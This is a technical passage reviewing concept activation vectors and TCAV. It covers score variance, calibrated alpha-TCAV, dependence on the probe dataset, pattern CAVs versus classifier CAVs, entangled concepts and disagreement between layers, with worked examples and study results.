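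For work that uses the vector itself, such as steering a model or removing a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible. That method also takes far less compute because it requires no training.

### Why the score can keep fluctuating

The TCAV score may remain unstable after the vector has settled, because it counts signs. Consider one picture, and let μ be its sensitivity along the average CAV. With a CAV from *N* pictures, the measured sensitivity *S* is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√*N*. The picture counts as 1 if *S* is positive and as 0 otherwise, so it counts as 1 with probability

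*p* = Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

where Φ is the same S-shaped curve as in α-TCAV, the cumulative normal distribution. The variance of this 0 or 1 is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. The table gives *p* for σ = 1, with the variance in brackets.

| μ | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 0.05 | 0.56 (0.25) | 0.69 (0.21) | 0.94 (0.05) |
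| 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.25) |

In the last row, adding pictures brings *S* closer to zero, but *S* is still positive as often as it is negative. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as 1 and one of −0.001 counts as 0, so the extra precision is lost.

In Schnoor and colleagues' model, the variance stays at 0.25 only if μ is exactly zero. For any other value it eventually vanishes, although this can take a great many example images. Getting the sign right in 95% of runs takes about 2.7 × σ²/μ² example images, which for σ = 1 is about 1,080 when μ = 0.05 and 27,000 when μ = 0.01. Wenkmann and Garreau make the stronger claim that pictures "on or near" the boundary between positive and negative sensitivity keep adding a constant amount of variance. That seems right only for pictures exactly on the boundary, which must be rare. A picture whose gradient is zero has zero sensitivity for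 every CAV, so it always counts as 0 and adds no variance. The fluctuations that remained at 300 example images therefore probably came mostly from sensitivities that were small but not zero.

Every picture's sensitivity uses the same CAV, so pictures with similar gradients flip together, and the flips may not cancel out over the many pictures of a class. If 100 borderline pictures flipped independently, the variance of their average would be only 0.0025. But in the last layer, where all pictures have the same gradient, one small change in the CAV can move the score from 0 to 1.

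How much this matters depends on the model. In the ResNet-50 layer from the first table, with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the TCAV score was 0.0396/*N* + 0.00134. The standard deviation therefore fell from 0.073 with 10 random pictures to 0.038 with 300, whereas an exact 1/*N* law would have reduced it to 0.013. An error of 0.04 hardly changes the meaning of a score of 0.9. The variance was much larger for a small network that predicts income from census data, with "male" and "female" as concepts. With hinge loss, the constant terms ranged from 0.05 to 0.10, which implies standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.31 however many random examples are used, so successive runs of that test could easily give scores of 0.5 and 0.8.

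### Averaging over several CAVs

Kim and colleagues dealt with this variation by training many CAVs and averaging their scores. If *r* scores are independent and each has variance *V*, their average has variance *V*/*r*, which falls as *r* grows, even where a larger *N* no longer helps. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this decline by dividing 2,000 random pictures into more and more groups and training one CAV per group. For a stable score, they recommend training many CAVs on modest numbers of pictures rather than one CAV on all of them.

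Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed set of pictures makes each CAV noisier, which pushes the average score towards 0.5. For the picture with μ = 0.05, a single CAV trained on 1,000 pictures gives the correct sign with probability 0.94, while ten CAVs trained on 100 pictures each have an expected average of only 0.69. Splitting makes the result more reproducible, with the variance dropping from 0.054 to 0.021, but the lower average makes a consistently positive sensitivity look mixed. The mean squared error, measured against the correct value of 1, doubles from about 0.06 to 0.12. For a picture with μ = 0, splitting only helps, because the expected score stays at 0.5 and the variance drops from 0.25 to 0.025.

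The objection applies only when pictures are limited. Random pictures are usually plentiful, so an analyst can draw a new full-size batch for each CAV. Concept pictures are scarce, but Kim and colleagues reused all of them in every run instead of dividing them up. Averaging those runs removes only the variation due to the random pictures, because any error from the choice of concept pictures is the same in every run.

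### Choosing α in α-TCAV

α-TCAV, the variant that replaces each picture's 0 or 1 with Φ(α*S*), needs only one CAV. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for α:

α* = √(*N*/(*r* − 1)) / σ

α† = √*N* / σ

With α*, the expected score is the same as when averaging *r* CAVs from a split budget. The variance is never larger, and for a neutral picture it is about a third smaller. With α†, the value is the probability that μ is positive, given the measured *S*.

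Because σ differs between pictures, in practice the method divides each sensitivity by its own standard error τ, where τ² = *g* · Cov(*v*)*g* and *g* is the picture's gradient. The class score is the average of Φ(*S*/τ) for α†, or of Φ(*S*/(τ√(*r* − 1))) for α*. For a picture with *S* = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the ordinary count is 1, the α† value is Φ(0.5) = 0.69, and the α* value with five CAVs (*r* = 5) is Φ(0.25) = 0.60.

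When the CAV is a difference of means, *S*/τ is the statistic of an ordinary test comparing two averages. The dot product of each example picture's activations with the gradient gives one number per picture. *S* is the difference between the average of these numbers for the concept pictures and the average for the random ones, and τ is the standard error of that difference. α† is therefore one minus the test's one-sided p-value.

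The derivation assumes that *S* is normally distributed across samples, that τ is known, and that every value of μ was equally plausible beforehand. The first assumption is reasonable for large samples. The last is more doubtful, because many concept-class pairs presumably have sensitivities close to zero. A prior that reflected this would bring the probabilities closer to 0.5.

The score of a neutral picture does not converge under either setting. If μ is zero, *S*/τ has the same distribution for every *N*, and the α† value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12 (about 0.083), which is lower than 0.25 but does not shrink as *N* grows. With α* and *r* = 5, the variance is 0.032, compared with 0.05 for averaging five CAVs. Keeping α fixed as *N* grows would make the value converge to 0.5, but it would no longer be a probability.

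Schnoor and colleagues tested both settings on bird photographs labelled with species and visible attributes. They trained three new classifiers on the fixed features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. For ten attributes and ten species, they computed CAVs from 40, 160 and 400 pictures, with 250 fresh samples for each combination. They compared each score with the sign given by a reference CAV estimated from separate pictures.

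As predicted, α* closely matched the mean of five averaged CAVs and had the lowest variance of the four methods. Ordinary TCAV had the highest variance. The α† values agreed best with the reference signs when the reference CAV came from all birds pooled. Neither setting changed the order of the concepts much, so an analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts gains little from using them.

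The results changed when the team built the reference CAV by comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species and then averaging over species. Against this reference, α* generally did better than α†. For some of the smoothed methods, the error in the class score rose slightly with more pictures. The extra pictures made the CAV a more precise estimate of the pooled direction, which differed from the species-balanced one.

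For a single picture, a calibrated probability of 0.99 from α† means that, under these assumptions, the logit almost certainly rises with a small step along the average CAV. This is easily mistaken for the probability that the model uses the concept, but it doesn't indicate how much the logit rises, since enough example images will bring the probability close to 0 or 1 for any nonzero μ. In the network that sorted bars by orientation, colour was irrelevant to the task but had small nonzero sensitivities, so it could have received a probability near 1. Relating the probability to the concept also requires assuming that the CAV represents it, and Schnoor and colleagues warn that agreement with a reference CAV does not establish that a CAV captures a causal effect.

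A class score is also ambiguous because it averages over the pictures in the class. A score of 0.7 could mean that the sign is uncertain for every picture, or that it is clearly positive for 70% of them and clearly negative for the rest.

### What the t-test tests

Wenkmann and Garreau describe TCAV's t-test as a way to make sure that an effect is not due to random variation. But every run uses the same concept images, so the null hypothesis is only that the average score for those images, over all possible sets of random images, is exactly 0.5.

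This hypothesis is almost always false, even for a meaningless concept. Suppose the "concept" is 30 pictures chosen at random. By chance, their mean activation will differ a little from the overall mean, and this difference enters the CAV of every run. If the CAVs are differences of means, the correlation between the CAVs of two runs is *N*/(*N* + 30), where *N* is the number of random pictures per run. It is 0.5 for *N* = 30 and 0.91 for *N* = 300. All the runs therefore share part of an accidental direction, and there is no reason for exactly half of a class's sensitivities along it to be positive. Using more random pictures makes the CAV steadier but also makes a false alarm more likely. This may partly explain why Pfau and colleagues got a significant result for every pair of concept and class they had chosen as unrelated.

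More runs have a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and Kim and colleagues' corrected threshold, an average score must differ from 0.5 by about 0.085 to be significant with 10 runs, 0.043 with 30 runs, and 0.010 with 500 runs. Extra runs require only computing time, so an analyst can make almost any difference significant without learning anything more about the concept pictures.

Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs instead of 0.5 addresses part of this problem. The analyst repeatedly draws two random sets of pictures, treats one as the concept, and records the score. Because the concept set changes each time, these scores include the chance variation that the original test leaves out.

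The analyst loses this benefit by comparing only the averages of the two groups of scores. In the last layer, random CAVs might score 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, for an average of 0.5, while the concept scores 1 in all 500 runs. A t-test on the averages would give a very large *t* of about 22, even though the concept's score isn't unusual, since half of the random directions also score 1. It would be sounder to calculate the share of random CAVs that score at least as far from neutral as the concept does. Even a small share would show only that the direction is unusual for the layer.

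### Different probe datasets, different explanations

More images from the same source can reduce sampling error, but an analyst also has to choose the source. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters by using two probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), are both subsets of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

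The first test used a simple model that predicts the network's answer as a weighted sum of a picture's concept labels. For "hockey arena", the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal and ice rink when the labels came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant and sky, while Pascal gave tire, sky and dog.

Network Dissection's labels also changed with the dataset. Of 123 filters that received a label from both datasets, about half got very different ones (the paper's main text counts 60 and its appendix 69). One filter was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Filters that respond to both concepts could explain only a few of these cases, since only 7 of the 69 passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04 for both. The low cutoff probably accounts for some of the disagreement. For example,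 one filter was labeled "bus" using Pascal, with an IoU of 0.279, but its ADE20k label, "tent", was a weak match, with an IoU of 0.042.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the datasets. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, where guessing gives 50%. But a concept's ADE20k and Pascal CAVs pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock". The layer has 512 activations, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero, so some of these pairs were no more alike than random vectors.

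The team compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how often a conclusion about a class would have changed. A small cosine between two CAVs also doesn't necessarily mean that they detect different things, because two classifiers can separate the same pictures well with quite different weights. But each sensitivity depends on the CAV's direction, and vectors nearly at right angles can easily give sensitivities with opposite signs.

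Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the differences to the images in the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's "bedroom" images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

They also measured how much each dataset can reveal about the network. They reset its last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's own answers. The original last layer would do this perfectly, but the retrained one agreed with it on only 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. An explanation restricted to named concepts uses less information than the retrained layer, so they treat these figures as upper bounds on what it could account for. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels.

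### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To check, they trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the concept or class above those without it. Average precision is normally lower for rare concepts, so the researchers used a normalised version that treats all concepts and classes as equally common.

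The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The team also looked at explanations from another method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, for ten randomly chosen scene classes. In each explanation, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. Easy concepts were not always more convincing. The easiest in the explanation of "indoor store" was "shanties", at 72.5%.

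The comparison favours the classes because their scores came from a network trained specifically to recognise them, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers trained on ready-made features, some with as few as 11 positive examples. Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. This rules out one explanation for the gap, but the shortage of examples could still explain it.

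Ramaswamy and colleagues regard learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. This requirement may be too strict, because a network could use a toilet as evidence for "bathroom" whenever it detects one, even if it misses most toilets. It would recognise bathrooms better than toilets by combining several unreliable cues. Low learnability is therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it cannot refute one.

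### How many concepts people can use

The third part of the study tested whether people can follow such explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of ten pictures, most participants marked which concepts on a list were present, while the screen showed the resulting scores for four scene classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw ten example pictures per class instead.

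| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer identified | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept lists, the third column gives how often the network's answer scored highest when the scores were calculated from the concepts participants marked. Guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time. Concept lists did hardly better than example pictures and took longer. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The conditions were also favourable, because the team used only pictures for which the explanation gave the network's answer when all concepts were marked correctly.

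In a second task, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's answers, and chose the one they preferred. They chose an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts 82% of the time, and the one with 64 concepts 6% of the time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from this that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit is mostly the participants' preference, because nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. Within the range tested, longer lists made people slower and less thorough, but the network's answer ranked first about as often as with shorter lists. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations in return for accuracy.

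## Whether the concept vector points at the concept

Using more example images makes a CAV more consistent, but it can still point in the wrong direction. An analyst testing for stripes wants the direction in which a layer's activations move when a picture gains stripes. The CAV comes from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate striped pictures from others, and those weights also depend on whatever else varies among the pictures.

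### Separating two groups versus following the concept

Suppose a layer has two activations, *x*₁ = *c* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *c* is the strength of the concept and *d* is unrelated noise, such as the brightness of the background. When *c* rises by 1, *x*₁ rises by 1 and *x*₂ doesn't change, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). But the best classifier uses *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *c* exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), which gives a CAV of (0.71, −0.71). The second weight is negative because subtracting *x*₂ cancels the noise, even though the concept doesn't affect *x*₂.

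A model whose logit is −*x*₂ does not use the concept. Its gradient is (0, −1) for every image, so its sensitivity along the classifier CAV is always 0 × 0.71 + (−1) × (−0.71) = +0.71, and the TCAV score is 1. The difference between the two groups' means is (1, 0) because the noise averages out, so the sensitivity along it is 0. The table adds three models that do use the concept.

| Logit | True effect of raising *c* by 1 | Sensitivity along the classifier CAV | Sensitivity along the difference of means |
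|---|---|---|---|
| −*x*₂ | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | 1 | −0.71 | 1 |

A classifier CAV can therefore show a dependence that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or give a real one the wrong sign. This can happen even when the noise doesn't cancel completely. If each activation also had its own noise, with the same variance as *d*, the best weights would be (1, −0.5). The first model's sensitivity would fall to 0.45, but its TCAV score would still be 1. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not reveal the error, because every run would produce nearly the same vector.

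Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, take this distinction from research on brain imaging and apply it to CAVs. Let *A* be the table of activations, with one row per picture, and *t* the list of concept labels. Leaving out the constant terms, one common kind of classifier CAV is the vector *h* that minimises

‖*t* − *Ah*‖ + λ‖*h*‖

which predicts the labels from all the activations together, with a penalty on large weights. A pattern CAV minimises

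‖*A* − *th*ᵀ‖

which predicts the activations from the labels. The solution is *h* = Cov(*A*, *t*) / Var(*t*), a separate calculation for each activation, so an activation that only helps to cancel noise gets a value of zero. When a picture either has the concept or lacks it, this formula reduces to the difference of means. It also works for labels with more than two values.

The CAV also depends on the scale of the activations. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one activation by γ divides its weight in a logistic regression without a penalty by γ. In the example, multiplying *x*₁ by 10 changes the classifier's weights to (0.1, −1), although the concept now moves *x*₁ by 10 instead of 1. The cosine between the CAV and the concept's direction drops from 0.71 to 0.10. Rescaling all activations to a common range before training reduces this problem, but analysts commonly skip it.

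### Tests with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV in trained networks, using pictures in which they could add or remove a concept. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a collection of X-rays of children's hands. They also used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. For each test picture, they made a version with the concept and a version without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations as the true direction. They measured the cosine between this direction and each CAV.

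In a VGG16, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers, on all three datasets. The classifier CAVs were better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it. High probe accuracy, which analysts often use to check a CAV, therefore doesn't guarantee that the CAV points in the right direction. The comparison favours pattern CAVs somewhat, because averaging the differences within pairs is nearly the same calculation as subtracting the two groups' means. But it is hard to think of a more direct way to measure how a concept moves the activations.

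To test the TCAV scores themselves, the team designed a FunnyBirds dataset in which the right answer is known. It has ten classes with 500 training pictures each. Each class has one defining part, such as a yellow beak or a red wing of a certain shape, and the program chose all other parts at random for each picture. A network can only classify these birds by their defining parts, so the score for the defining part should be far from 0.5. The team averaged |TCAV − 0.5| over the classes, and the highest possible average is 0.5.

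Pattern CAVs reached 0.5 in all three networks tested, a VGG16, a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet-B0. CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier reached it only in the ResNet18. Maps of the sensitivity at each position suggest that noise caused the shortfall. With pattern CAVs, the positive sensitivity was concentrated on the defining part, while classifier CAVs added positive and negative noise elsewhere. For one wing in the VGG16, the negative noise was large enough to make the total sensitivity negative.

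The ResNet18 result may mean little because only averaging and a linear step follow the last block of a ResNet. A score measured at that block's output is therefore always 0 or 1, so its distance from 0.5 is 0.5 even for a random vector. Pahde and colleagues suggest instead that sensitivity in this network spreads over the whole picture, which makes noise in particular places less harmful. Their measure also ignores signs, so a part that wrongly scored 0 would count as a success. The network had to use every concept tested, so the experiment shows that pattern CAVs detect real dependence but doesn't show that they give neutral scores to parts the network ignores.

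The team also used CAVs to make networks stop relying on the timestamps. They trained each network further with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along the CAV, which should only work if the CAV points at the timestamp. In the VGG16's heatmaps, the share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with classifier CAVs. In the ResNet18, accuracy on pictures that all had timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with a pattern CAV and to at most 60% with the others, but the pattern CAV also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. For the brightened X-rays in the ResNet18, however, the best classifier CAV raised accuracy from 48% to 74%, compared with 67% for the pattern CAV.

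### What pattern CAVs do not cure

A difference of means removes the effect of noise only if the noise is unrelated to the concept. If striped pictures also tend to contain savannah, the savannah becomes part of the vector. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. The vector also has sampling error, so a single run on the first model in the table would score 0 or 1 by chance.

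A pattern CAV is still a single direction, so it can fail for concepts in scattered clusters, and sensitivity along it is still low for saturated concepts. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier CAVs for a different task, deciding whether a new picture contains the concept.

### Entangled concepts

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three ways ordinary classifier CAVs can mislead: entanglement with other concepts, dependence on position, and inconsistency between layers. To do this, they built Elements, a program that draws pictures of four simple objects, each with its own colour, shape, texture, size and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and one picture can belong to several. A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on the standard version of Elements. Nicolson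 and colleagues argue that a network this accurate must use colour, shape and texture as the class definitions require.

They call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a second concept, meaning that the activations of pictures with the second concept lie further along the CAV than the activations of pictures without it. To test for this, they train about 30 CAVs for each concept and compute the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of different concepts.

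Networks trained on three versions of the dataset differed in how similar their CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the two CAVs showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

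The entanglement also affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the second, "red" did too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use redness and that the high score was misleading. That doesn't quite follow, because every red object in the second version is a triangle, and a network that counted redness as extra evidence for triangles could be just as accurate. Testing it on pictures of red squares, which that version never contains, would help show whether it uses redness.

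The vectors for mutually exclusive concepts had negative cosines with one another. The vector for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green", and a high score for red could partly reflect that blue lowers the network's output. The choice of example images may be enough to explain the negative cosines, though Nicolson and colleagues attribute them to how the network encodes colours. The "red" examples contained only red objects, while the random pictures contained all colours, so subtracting the random average from the red average also subtracts some blue and green. If *k* equally common colours had perpendicular directions of equal length, the difference-of-means CAVs of any two would have a cosine of −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The team did find weaker negative cosines in the version with more colours.

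Real photographs have no such design to compare with. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was among them because many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the cosine similarities between CAVs match how related one would expect the concepts to be, and treating a high score as possibly due to a related concept.

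### Dependence on position

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate entry for every filter at every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". A map of spatial norms tests for this. To calculate the norm at each position, the analyst squares the CAV's entries for all filters, adds them and takes the square root. For example, two filters with entries of 0.3 and −0.4 give a norm of 0.5. Their average would be close to zero, although both entries can contribute to the sensitivity. Where the norm is near zero, the gradient has almost no influence on the score.

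When Nicolson and colleagues spread the example objects over the whole picture in Elements, individual CAVs had uneven maps, but the unevenness varied with the random pictures used and disappeared on averaging. When they placed all the objects on the left or the right, the maps became lopsided to match. They got a similar result on ImageNet by greying out either the middle or the edges of striped pictures.

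Position-specific CAVs can also be useful, because they can reveal that a network treats a concept differently in different places. The team trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. These scores are correct because the class was defined by position. An analyst who wants a general "stripes" vector should inspect the map first. If the examples share a position by accident, flipping some of them can help. For a skin classifier, random flips made the CAV for dark picture borders more accurate, although its map remained uneven.

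### When layers disagree

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its result can depend on which layer the analyst chooses. In the network trained on Elements, TCAV found that the shape "cross" had a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Probes detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in each layer tested, so a failed probe doesn't explain the contradiction. In the ResNet-50, TCAV scores from one late layer suggested that stripes favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested no effect.

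To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared each score with the average score of random CAVs in the same layer. Their consistency score is

|2 × (share of layers above the random score − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers lie on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 96 concept-class pairs in eight layers of the ResNet-50. If each of the eight layers were on a random side, the expected average would be about 0.27, so the layers agreed far more than they would by chance. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or lower.

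Some disagreement is unavoidable. Let *f* be the part of the network between two layers. Two vectors, *u* in the earlier layer and *v* in the later one, have exactly the same effect if

*f*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v*

for every set of activations *a*. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires *f* to be a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with every step of *u*. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to have this form. A single step that replaces negative numbers with zero already breaks the rule. If *u* is −1, an activation of 3 falls by 1, an activation of 0.4 falls by 0.4, and an activation of −2 has no effect on the output at all, so no single *v* can match all three.

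The team also measured the gap between the two sides of the equation in trained networks, using steps of 1% of the average activation length. In the ResNet-50, the gap was smaller for two "striped" CAVs than for random CAVs, so the layers have something in common. But even a vector optimised to close the gap did not close it fully.

TCAV doesn't need a condition this strict, because its scores depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. Calculus explains more directly why scores differ between layers. A tiny step *u* in the earlier layer produces the step *Ju* in the later layer, where the matrix *J* contains the rate at which each later activation changes with each earlier one. The sensitivity along *u* in the earlier layer therefore equals the sensitivity along *Ju* in the later one. If *u* is the earlier layer's CAV and the two layers' scores differ, the later layer's CAV must point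 in a different direction from *Ju*.

CAVs for the same concept can differ between layers without either being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures that activate the CAV for "car" in successive layers. The pictures for early layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed whole sections of cars, so the vectors seem to capture different aspects of the concept. They recommend testing several layers and drawing no firm conclusion if the scores conflict.

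### Fusing layers or choosing one

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to remove the disagreement by combining the CAVs from all the layers into one global vector. A small network for each layer first compresses its CAVs to a common length. Another network then aligns the compressed CAVs, moving those for the same concept closer together and away from CAVs trained on random pictures. A final network merges the results into one vector, which the method translates back into each layer to compute ordinary TCAV scores. This final network is trained to minimise the variance of the TCAV scores across layers while keeping the translated vectors similar to the layers' aligned CAVs.

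The table gives the average score for the class "zebra" across layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets.

| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Fused vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
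| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |

The scores vary less between layers, as expected, because the method is trained to reduce that variation. He and colleagues consider "zigzagged" irrelevant to zebras and present its lower score in GoogLeNet as an improvement. But in the other two networks, the fused vector gives "zigzagged" at least as high a score as "striped", and this result is at least as consistent across layers as it was before fusion. The scores can't show whether these networks really are that sensitive to zigzags, which is conceivable because a zebra's stripes bend, or whether fusion has made a wrong result more consistent. People who control the example images can also manipulate TCAV scores, and He and colleagues found that fusion weakened this effect without removing it.

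*E-TCAV* proposes measuring only the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and using its score for the final layers of the network. Because the sensitivity at that layer is the same for every picture, multiplying the class's weights by the CAV once replaces running every picture in the class through the network. The method uses pattern CAVs, which made the scores vary less from run to run than the usual classifier did.

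To check whether the penultimate layer can stand in for the others, *E-TCAV* defines the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. Across five datasets and four kinds of network, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for layers up to four before the penultimate one. An agreement of 0.75 is weaker than it sounds, because it allows an average difference of 0.25, enough to move a TCAV score from a clear 0.75 to a neutral 0.5. Two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have an expected agreement of 0.67.

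The score has a different meaning in the penultimate layer, where a single CAV gives either 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 over 30 CAVs therefore means that 24 of them pointed the same way relative to the class's weights. In an earlier layer, 0.8 could mean that the concept favours the class in 80% of that class's pictures. Nicolson and colleagues leave out layers followed only by linear steps for this reason. The penultimate-layer score seems a reasonable proxy for quickly screening many concepts, but it cannot show whether a concept's influence differs between pictures.

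### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement between layers makes it less likely that a score is peculiar to one layer. But the layers' results are not independent, because the layers belong to the same network and their CAVs come from the same example images. An error in those images can affect all of the CAVs.

Nicolson and colleagues applied their tests to a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. Many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. But the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast pictures were random, where guessing gives 50%. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but then CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other,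 probably because they shared the same contrast pictures. The team concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for these concepts, despite the agreement between layers.

The example with two activations shows that concept vectors from different layers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If the next layer doubles both activations, the best classifier there again has weights in the direction (1, −1), and the model that ignores the concept again has a TCAV score of 1. Either layer would be a perfect proxy for the other, and fusing the two vectors would preserve the error. Comparing pictures before and after adding the concept would expose it, because the activations move along (1, 0) in both layers and the CAV's cosine with that direction is only 0.71.

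## Telling a concept the model uses from one that only accompanies it

Comparing pictures before and after adding a concept also reveals an error that affects pattern CAVs as much as classifier CAVs. This error occurs when the example pictures share something besides the concept, and the model responds to that instead.

### A companion in the examples

Suppose one activation, *x*₁, measures stripes and another, *x*₂, measures savannah. Every striped picture also shows savannah, and the contrast pictures show neither. Apart from noise, the striped pictures lie at (1, 1) and the contrast pictures at (0, 0). The difference between the two means is (1, 1), and a linear classifier gives the same direction if both activations are equally noisy. Scaled to unit length, the CAV is therefore (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71).

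A model whose logit is *x*₂ depends only on the savannah. Its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, so its sensitivity to "striped" is always 0.71 and its TCAV score is 1. But adding stripes to an animal in savannah moves the activations from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and leaves the logit at 1. The table compares this model with two others.

| Logit | Sensitivity along the CAV | Effect of adding only stripes | Effect of adding only savannah |
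|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TCAV cannot distinguish these three models, and more pictures from the same source would not help. The problem remains even when the companion is missing from some examples. If 60% of the striped pictures and 40% of the others show savannah, the difference between the means is (1, 0.2). The second model's sensitivity along this direction is only 0.20, but it is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is still 1.

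Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that looks only at an animal's colour. If 90% of the cats in the data are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the CAVs for "cat" and for the colour may lie close together, and TCAV may then link "cat" to the output. *ICON decomposition* reviews earlier work that found a similar problem in a collection of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and moving an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair.

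### The causal concept effect

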